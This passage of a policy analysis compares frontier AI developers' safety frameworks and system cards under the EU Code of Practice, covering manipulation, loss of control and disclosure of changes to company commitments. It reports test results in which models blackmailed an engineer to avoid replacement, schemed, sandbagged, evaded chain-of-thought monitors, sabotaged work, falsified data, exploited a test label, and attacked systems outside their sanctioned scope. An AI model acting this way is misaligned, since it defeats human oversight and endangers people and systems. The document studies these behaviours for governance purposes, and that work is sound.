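The *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review points out that many of these elements already existed and that Google has mainly made them clearer. The sequence is close to the Code's cycle of identifying, analysing and accepting or rejecting risks.

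Google carries out the full capability assessment before a new model's first external release, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if its capabilities are meaningfully better and Google believes they could undermine its earlier case for the model's safety. This sensibly avoids repeating work on minor updates, but Google itself decides which updates are minor.

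Google now recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach a critical level for misuse, where earlier versions of its framework recommended level 2. The number refers to a scale for protecting model weights from the think tank RAND. The plus means extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. This may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

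These levels are recommendations. Google can accept weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other companies protect similar models to the same degree. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. When it assesses the remaining misuse risk, it may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's new policy contains the same kind of reasoning. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against each other, standards could fall across the industry.

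The GovAI reviewer welcomed the lower thresholds and stronger security but found some of the definitions too loose. The tracked and critical levels for CBRN weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain the boundary between them. Google also does not specify the tests for stealth and situational awareness, which the reviewer considers arguably the most important new threshold.

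### Who is responsible for the risk

The Code's Commitment 8 is a good test of the new governance passages because it sets a specific requirement. According to the European Commission's October 2026 report, signatories must describe in their Safety and Security Frameworks how they have allocated the commitment's four responsibilities. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

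The table shows how far the three companies' public documents cover the four responsibilities. The Anthropic column describes version 3.0 of its voluntary policy.

| Responsibility | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by senior governing bodies | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust approve some Risk Reports | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
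| Ownership of each risk | No named owner | No named owner for each risk | No named owner |
| Support and monitoring | Safety Advisory Group; legal and compliance reviews | Responsible Scaling Officer | Legal, compliance and safety reviews |
| Independent assurance | Outside audits of security; none specified for the risk process as a whole | Yearly third-party review of main procedures | Security testing; none specified for the risk process as a whole |

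In its one-paragraph governance section, Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The Code requires signatories to define and assign responsibilities across all organisational levels, so Google is largely repeating the requirement and saying that it complies. The section does not name anyone who can block a release or explain what happens when teams disagree. The GovAI reviewer also complained about these omissions.

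OpenAI gives more detail, naming the body that oversees systemic risk for the EU. It also lists the officials who can propose changes to the framework, including the heads of safety systems and preparedness and the chief information security officer, though being able to propose changes does not make them responsible for a risk. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs deployment.

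The companies may allocate responsibilities more precisely in the documents they send to the AI Office. They also wrote these passages before the Commission published its report, so a passage from April or May 2026 with little detail could reflect uncertainty about the requirement. That explanation will be less plausible at the next yearly review.

### How much of the change did companies disclose?

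When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes an explanation, and most readers will rely on it. Zhu measured how much these explanations leave out. The study covers every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' frameworks, and traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it, how firmly it bound the company or what followed from it. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

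Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation, and together they contained 392 material changes. Companies did not clearly announce 252 of these changes (64%). That count includes changes that a company mentioned only in general terms, such as by saying that it had adjusted its procedures. Excluding these, the count was 118 (30%).

The four explained revisions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since the start of 2025 that the study traced in full look like this.

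| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Unclear or unannounced (strict) | Unannounced (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |

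OpenAI had already weakened many of its commitments before the EU duties applied. Anthropic and Google continued the loosening afterwards, and only Google's latest revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure does not measure how much weaker the documents became overall, because it leaves out additions and counts a change in meeting frequency the same as the loss of a promise to pause.

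Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they did not clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they seem to describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether this is deliberate.

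The length of an explanation made little difference to whether it listed every change. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its safety policy, most of them on why it was loosening its commitments, but still left some changes out. For instance, it did not mention dropping its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions of the policy, but not for version 3.0, which was the largest revision.

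A significant weakness of the study is that AI models from Anthropic's Claude family did much of the coding, including all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether a company had announced the change. Their agreement score on announcements was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. As Zhu re-examined disputed cases, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies weakened more commitments than they strengthened is therefore more reliable than any exact rate of unannounced changes.

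A company could meet the Code's changelog requirement with a general statement of the kind that Zhu counts as only partly announcing a change. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. The AI Office already receives each update from signatories, so it can compare the versions itself. Other readers have to compare them by hand, and can only do so for versions that companies leave online.

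### Should compliance have its own document?

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar reasons for keeping their compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says the newer document applies that framework to specific obligations. Anthropic wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to reflect what it believes best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements. With separate documents, a company can experiment with its voluntary policy without checking every sentence against two laws.

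The GovAI reviewer of Google's framework considers separate documents unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep one. METR's (2025) single-framework template offers some practical support for this view. It marks which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A company could use the last category for voluntary commitments and still keep everything in one place.

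Avoiding legal risk may be another motive for separation, although neither company gives it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, so a company that put its most ambitious promises in that document would risk a fine each time it fell short. Separation could therefore encourage companies to promise more, but regulators would find the additional promises the hardest to enforce.

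The voluntary policies go further than the compliance documents in some respects and less far in others. Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap come from its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues chose to score version 2.2 of that policy instead of Anthropic's compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. But the compliance framework now covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation, and the voluntary policy has no thresholds for any of these. OpenAI's compliance document counts much smaller disasters as severe than its voluntary policy does.

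Having two documents also makes it easier to lose track of a commitment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained detailed plans for security audits, including independent testing by renowned experts. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says more generally that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 did not connect the two passages.

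Changes have also passed in the other direction, from Anthropic's voluntary policy to the compliance framework it wrote for regulators. Anthropic revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research in June and July 2026, and in the July changelog it gave alignment with the latest Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason.

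## Did developers add manipulation and loss of control to the risks they assess?

Since August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added harmful manipulation to a published framework. OpenAI has no public threshold for it, while Google has set one and tied safeguards to it. The companies' treatment of loss of control changed less because all three were already working on it, often under other names.

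Manipulation and loss of control are a good test of whether a legal list of risks changes what developers assess. Nearly all the frameworks METR compared in March 2025 already covered biological or chemical weapons, so their inclusion in a 2026 framework is poor evidence of change. Few of the frameworks in that comparison covered manipulation.

### What the two risks cover

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. It can target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters had in mind persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in longer conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. A network of fake accounts before an election would count, and so could a chatbot that gradually talks an official into a decision.

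People could lose control of a model if it pursues aims its developers did not intend (misalignment), deceives them, or improves itself without supervision.

Deception is relevant to both risks. A model that lies to voters on a user's instructions is manipulating them, and developers may be losing control of a model that lies to them about its own work.

### OpenAI dropped persuasion, then listed manipulation

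OpenAI was already testing for manipulation before the EU obligations took effect. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as one of four risk categories. Sherwood News described one of the tests on the o1 models, called MakeMePay, in which one AI model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another model that has been told it just received $100. The con artist succeeded about 25% of the time before OpenAI added safeguards and about 11% afterwards.

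OpenAI removed persuasion, and with it manipulation, from its framework in April 2025, three and a half months before the EU duties began. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The new version still covered biological weapons, hacking, and an important part of loss of control, models that improve themselves and escape human control. Fortune (2025) reported that the update as a whole split safety experts.

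OpenAI included manipulation again in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. The framework defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. This definition is narrower than the Code's, which also mentions beliefs and covers manipulation in private conversations.

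OpenAI's section on manipulation is also much less detailed than its sections on cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Each of those defines three risk tiers, with examples of what a model in each tier could do. OpenAI defines no tiers for manipulation, writing that "this risk tier is subject to further research". It calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from the other three risks, but not yet from manipulation.

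OpenAI decides whether to release a model partly by reviewing the tiers for each risk and allowing a safety margin. It has published no tiers for manipulation, so outsiders can't tell how manipulative a model would have to be for OpenAI to hold it back.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 did not fill the gap. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's Preparedness verdicts on cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the model's safety, none of which concerns manipulation.

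OpenAI tested some related behaviour by simulating long conversations to check for emotional reliance and measuring how often the model misreported its own work on coding tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misreported its work four times as often as Astra. But neither test measures how well a model could change people's opinions on behalf of a user who wanted to mislead them.

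### Is monitoring after release enough?

One could read OpenAI's approach as a minimal response to a legal list of risks, because the company dropped the risk when it was free to choose and restored it only in a document for regulators, with no tiers and no estimate of the harm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but the reasons were a cyber threshold and a security incident.

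There is also a reasonable case for OpenAI's position that tests before release measure this risk badly. MakeMePay measures how often one model gets another to give it money, and it is hard to infer from that how voters would react to a propaganda campaign. The damage from an influence operation also depends on the operator's accounts, budget and audience, which a laboratory test lacks, while monitoring can catch real campaigns.

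This argument works fairly well for influence operations but much less well for manipulation in conversation, because researchers can have people talk to a model and measure whether they change their minds. Monitoring also starts too late to inform the decision to release a model. Even if OpenAI is right to rely on monitoring, it could specify what it would have to find before restricting or withdrawing a model.

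The Code also calls for other steps, including setting measurable tiers for every listed risk. OpenAI may set these tiers in the full Framework it gives the AI Office. The list has changed which risks OpenAI names publicly, but there is little public evidence that it has changed what the company tests.

### Google set a threshold

Google added a critical capability level for manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, on 22 September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said the level built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. That research may have made it possible for Google to write a threshold, and the Code may have prompted the company to do so that autumn.

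Under Google DeepMind's current framework, a model reaches the level if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially" change what they believe and do in certain high-stakes contexts. This must also be reasonably likely to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. This definition is closer than OpenAI's to the Code's, because it includes beliefs and applies to conversations. But Google DeepMind doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or explain how large a change must be to count as substantial.

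If a model reaches the level for manipulation, Google has to develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. Before releasing the model outside the company, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and get internal approval. Google recommends protecting the model's weights at Security Level 2+, the same as for cyber and CBRN risks. It considers costlier security hard to justify because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

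Google also calls its manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It has not set a lower, "tracked" level for manipulation, as it has for CBRN weapons. But in November 2025 it reported an assessment of Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation with human participants, and concluded that the model had not reached the level.

Google's work weakens OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring. Both companies consider the science immature, but Google still wrote a provisional threshold and tested a model against it.

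### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic was slower than Google to act on manipulation. Before the Code, it mentioned highly persuasive models only in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Its compliance framework has had early tiers for manipulation since March 2026, but the changelog entry doesn't show which tests or safeguards go with them.

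Anthropic and OpenAI both added manipulation to the documents they wrote for regulators, while their voluntary policies had no threshold for it. If new research had persuaded them that manipulation was a severe risk, they would probably have added it to their voluntary policies too, since both companies use those to set out their own views. SB 53 does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, so the Code is the more likely reason they added it.

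xAI signed the Code chapter that contains the list. Its August 2025 risk management framework nevertheless had only two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, it set an unusually precise limit: a model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4, which came out that summer, scored below the limit.

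Anyone can check xAI's number by running the benchmark, which is an advantage over the other companies' thresholds. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Honest answers on a benchmark are also weak evidence that people could stop a model acting against their wishes.

### How OpenAI and Google define loss of control

OpenAI's definition of loss of control starts with almost the same words as the Code's. It then adds evading the controls of a developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Those additions come from SB 53, so OpenAI has a legal reason to cover this risk besides the EU list.

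OpenAI divides the risk into three tiers based on how well a model can work alone and how well it can hide what it is doing.

| Tier | Working alone | Hiding its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow scenarios and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
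| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, which its Preparedness Framework already tracked.

In April 2026, Google merged its separate section on misalignment, which it had also called exploratory, with its thresholds for AI research. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* presumes that Google did so because the two risks arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards.

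The lowest threshold in the merged section is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns models that could evade basic oversight. Two critical levels are above it, one for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

Google had already defined the stealth level in nearly the same way in version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, before the Code was final. The main change in 2026 was to say what happens when a model reaches that level. Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. If that risk is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can also accept the risk if it judges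 that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question.

Covering internal use matters because a model could escape control before any customer has access to it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only when a model might circumvent oversight.

### Are the levels too vague to apply?

The GovAI reviewer objects that Google doesn't specify its tests for the stealth level, and calls the level's definition "notably vague". Google does have suitable tests. In a 2025 paper, its researchers published sixteen, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness, and found no concerning results in the models they tried. Google cites that paper in a footnote about safety cases but doesn't specify which results would mean that a model had reached the level. The reviewer's objection about tests therefore still applies, although Google could answer it fairly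 easily.

OpenAI's tiers are more detailed, but they too are difficult to apply, as results in the GPT-6 Astra system card illustrate. OpenAI told the model to deliberately underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the model's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar test with programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's attempts.

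Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better in other tests. OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's systems while it did ordinary coding work. Astra almost never evaded a specialised monitor with access to everything it did, though it sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent alarm in OpenAI's regular monitoring system. In another experiment, Astra had to secretly solve difficult maths problems during a coding task, and a monitor with full access caught it every time.

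Astra meets Tier 2's requirement to "reliably" evade detection across "a variety of evaluation methods" if reading the chain of thought and spotting deliberate underperformance count as enough variety, but not if the model must also evade monitors that see its actions. OpenAI concedes that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This resembles part of the description of Tier 3, although it concerns only one kind of evasion.

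OpenAI also doesn't explain how to classify a model that is better at hiding its behaviour than at working alone, or the reverse. Its Preparedness verdicts don't resolve this. The closest verdict is on AI self-improvement, where OpenAI found that Astra was below the "High" threshold.

Google's looser wording might be easier to apply in a case like this. A model reaches the stealth level as soon as Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control, so uncertainty counts towards treating it as dangerous. Astra's ability to hide its reasoning would probably be enough for the stealth half of the definition. There is also evidence of situational awareness, since Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting. But the wording gives Google a lot of freedom, because Google decides what counts as ruling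 something out.

The risk of losing control of a model depends on whether it would try to evade control, as well as whether it could. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so it might behave differently in real systems. OpenAI's tiers describe only abilities, so they do not account for a result like this, whereas Google considers a model's tendencies when it assesses the remaining risk.

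### What prompted OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI introduced strong safeguards against loss of control in the summer of 2026. Constantin reports that it did so because it had found that Astra might meet the critical threshold for cyber capability, and because one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. Neither trigger was a model reaching one of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers.

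OpenAI responded by requiring new monitoring during reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) for all models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use, internally and for customers, and tests the model's alignment before staff can use it.

More voluntary measures followed in September. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI set out how it would disclose cases of misalignment and published six reports. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

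These measures go well beyond any that OpenAI has publicly tied to its loss-of-control tiers. The incident and the cyber threshold explain them better than the Code's list does.

### How far each developer has gone

A developer can respond to a listed risk in four steps: name it, define a threshold, report a test, and tie a safeguard to the threshold. The table shows the last step for which there is clear public evidence. For xAI, the table describes the August 2025 framework.

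| Developer and risk | Risk named | Threshold defined | Test reported | Safeguard tied to threshold | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, manipulation | Yes, since May 2026 | No | Persuasion tests on o1; no Preparedness verdict for Astra | No; relies on general monitoring | Naming the risk |
| Google, manipulation | Yes, since September 2025 | One exploratory level | Yes, on Gemini 3 Pro | Yes: safety case, internal approval and recommended security level | Completes all four |
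| Anthropic, manipulation | Yes, since March 2026 | Early tiers | Unclear | Unclear | Threshold |
| xAI, manipulation | Not as a separate category | No | Unclear | No | Before the first step |
| OpenAI, loss of control | Yes | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Yes, on GPT-6 Astra | No; the cyber threshold and an incident prompted the main safeguards | Test |
| Google, loss of control | Yes, as misalignment | One tracked level, plus two critical levels for AI research | Yes, sixteen tests in 2025 | Yes: periodic risk assessment, with more safeguards if needed | Completes all four |
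| Anthropic, loss of control | Yes | Risk tiers, revised in March 2026 | Yes, alignment tests in system cards | Unclear | Test |
| xAI, loss of control | Yes | Less than 50% dishonest answers on MASK | Yes, on Grok 4 | Yes: a condition for deployment | Completes all four, with a weak measure |

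## What do system cards show about testing and safeguards before and after the rules?

System cards from 2026 contain much more than those from early 2025 about attacks on safeguards, misaligned behaviour and developers' internal use of their own models. But the leading developers were already testing for dangerous abilities, bringing in outside testers and looking for misaligned behaviour before August 2025. Most of the change is in how much they test and report. The clearest additions are Google's and Anthropic's separate risk reports and OpenAI's account of how it controls its own use of a model.

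The comparison covers two models from each company: OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026). The Google pair spans the shortest period, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card came out before the Commission could enforce the rules.

### What the Code asks of an evaluation

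An appendix to the Code's safety chapter sets requirements for evaluating models. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, such as virology, along with enough time, staff, computing power and access to the model. They must also test whether safeguards work and how easily people can get around them. When the company compares the results with its acceptance criteria, it must leave a safety margin.

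Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. The Code also exempts a company that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company names its testers, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the testers had "adequate" time, which depends on the model and the test. Companies can also leave this information out of a system card without breaching the Code, because they give the full account to the AI Office in the confidential Model Report.

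### The cards side by side

The table gives examples of what the three companies published on each item. An item missing from the table may still appear in one of the cards.

| Item | First half of 2025 | November 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities tested | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber offence and AI research, at all three companies | The same areas, plus Astra's ability to evade monitoring |
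| Elicitation | Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 trained not to refuse | OpenAI tested Astra without refusals, and with up to 64 helper agents |
| Outside testers | METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs for o3; Deloitte and Apollo Research among those for Opus 4 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed companies for Astra |
| Attacks on safeguards | OpenAI ran a monitor on conversations its testers had flagged | OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers |
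| Misaligned behaviour | Anthropic reported blackmail by Opus 4 in a fictional scenario | OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra |
| Internal use | No separate section in the o3 card | A separate section in the Astra card |
| Reason for accepting the risk | OpenAI placed o3 below its "High" threshold in every category | Anthropic compared Opus 5 with a more capable model it had already assessed; OpenAI cited Astra's safeguards and better alignment |
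| Publication | Same day for o3 and Opus 4; about three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same day for Astra; five days after release for Anthropic's separate report on Opus 4.6 |

### Google: from a late card to a separate risk report

Google had the most room to improve. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published it a week later. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its models' abilities, limitations and risk assessments.

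Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. The company left the details to a technical report, due once the 2.5 series became generally available, and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". Google said it had tested the model before release, so its late publication does not necessarily mean it failed to test.

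Fuller results followed before August. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' dangerous-capability tests. It found that Google had reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's CBRN tests in moderate detail, with numerical results, comparisons with other models and some human baselines. Google had also stated how the model compared with the thresholds in its safety framework.

The Gemini 3 Pro documents from November 2025 went further. Google DeepMind says its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has more information than its earlier cards, and a separate report covers the model's severe risks. In the CBRN part of that report, Google DeepMind uses published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts to identify scenarios in which the model could give attackers real help, then estimates how much harm could result. It calls these estimates "highly uncertain" because there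 is little historical data, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most.

Google's addition of these estimates is more likely than most changes to be an effect of the Code, because the Code requires such estimates and companies rarely made them before August 2025. But Google had also revised its own framework two months earlier, so the timing alone doesn't show why it added them.

Google still publishes short model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has the same stated purpose as the April 2025 card, to provide "essential information". The full results are in separate safety reports, which Google DeepMind lists on its frontier safety page, so judging Google by its model cards alone would understate what it publishes.

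### Anthropic: more tests, then a separate argument about sabotage

Anthropic had less to add to its system cards. The Future of Life Institute counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in the Claude Opus 4 card and rated their detail as high. In one, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Others included red-teaming by experts at Deloitte, difficult virology questions and attempts to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

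The same card contained a long assessment of misaligned behaviour. In its best-known test, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published these findings in May 2025, more than two months before the EU duties began.

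In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covered tests of safeguards, the model's ability to sabotage work and its awareness of being tested. Anthropic also promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports use the evidence to make an argument about whether a model is likely to cause harm on its own initiative, which readers of a normal system card have to assemble themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 links to the first report written under the promise, which came out on 10 February 2026, five days after the model.

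Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its conclusion about alignment risk on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 is no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties. This reasoning resembles the Code's exemption for similarly safe models, although Anthropic presents the tests as part of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Relying on the earlier judgment avoids duplicate work, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

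A card can also cover one model with two levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of the company's latest model, released in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Tests of the model's capabilities therefore apply to both forms, but tests of Fable's safeguards are of little use for judging the risk from people with access to Mythos.

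### OpenAI: how the tests changed between o3 and Astra

OpenAI's pair of system cards shows the changes in the most detail. The o3 card already covered the three categories OpenAI still tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed o3 below the "High" threshold in all three. Astra is at "High" for biological and chemical weapons and at "Critical", the top level, for cybersecurity.

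For biology, "High" means a model could give meaningful help to novices trying to create a known threat. OpenAI tested Astra on four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared the scores with thresholds based on how human experts performed. Astra refuses some of these questions, which could make it seem less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as correct.

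| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, one only because of the adjustment. OpenAI treated the model as "High" as a precaution, but noted that studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion. This is a sensible way to allow for error, and it partly serves the purpose of the Code's safety margin. But OpenAI doesn't state how far below a threshold a model must score to count as safe.

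The question matters more for the "Critical" biology threshold, which covers helping experts design new threats. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new, and ran them partly on a version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests. The model scored below the threshold on all four. On the test of predicting which variants of a virus shell would package successfully, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set that threshold with expert guidance and calls it preliminary, so it's difficult to judge how much safety the gap provides.

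OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in an older test, where a less detailed card would have given only the score. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. Some earlier versions of Astra worked out from the label "single_true" in the test environment that only one was correct. OpenAI is retiring the test.

### OpenAI's cyber tests against real software

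Fixed benchmarks became less useful as the models improved. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that some of this score came from memorization. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized.

OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code in 31.5% of attempts, while GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, did so in 5.5%. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

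OpenAI's experts then gave Astra real targets. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the protections of a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

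Elicitation was strong for Astra, which had web access, source code, research tools, OpenAI's highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents. When METR tested o3, it used only simple agent software and warned that better elicitation might produce higher scores.

Irregular, a security company that also tested o3 under its former name, Pattern Labs, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. But Irregular did not see Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's tests had no internet access, which may partly explain why its results were less alarming. OpenAI relied on the more worrying evidence from its own experts and classified Astra as "Critical".

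### Did outside testers get more time and access?

OpenAI named more outside testers for Astra than for o3, and they covered more subjects, but it is less clear that the testers had enough time. METR got access to o3 about three weeks before release and described its testing as relatively brief. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. On two of those days it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's chain of thought.

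Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

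The UK AI Security Institute also ran short of time. It measured whether Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have nothing to read when Astra works this way. The institute made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors.

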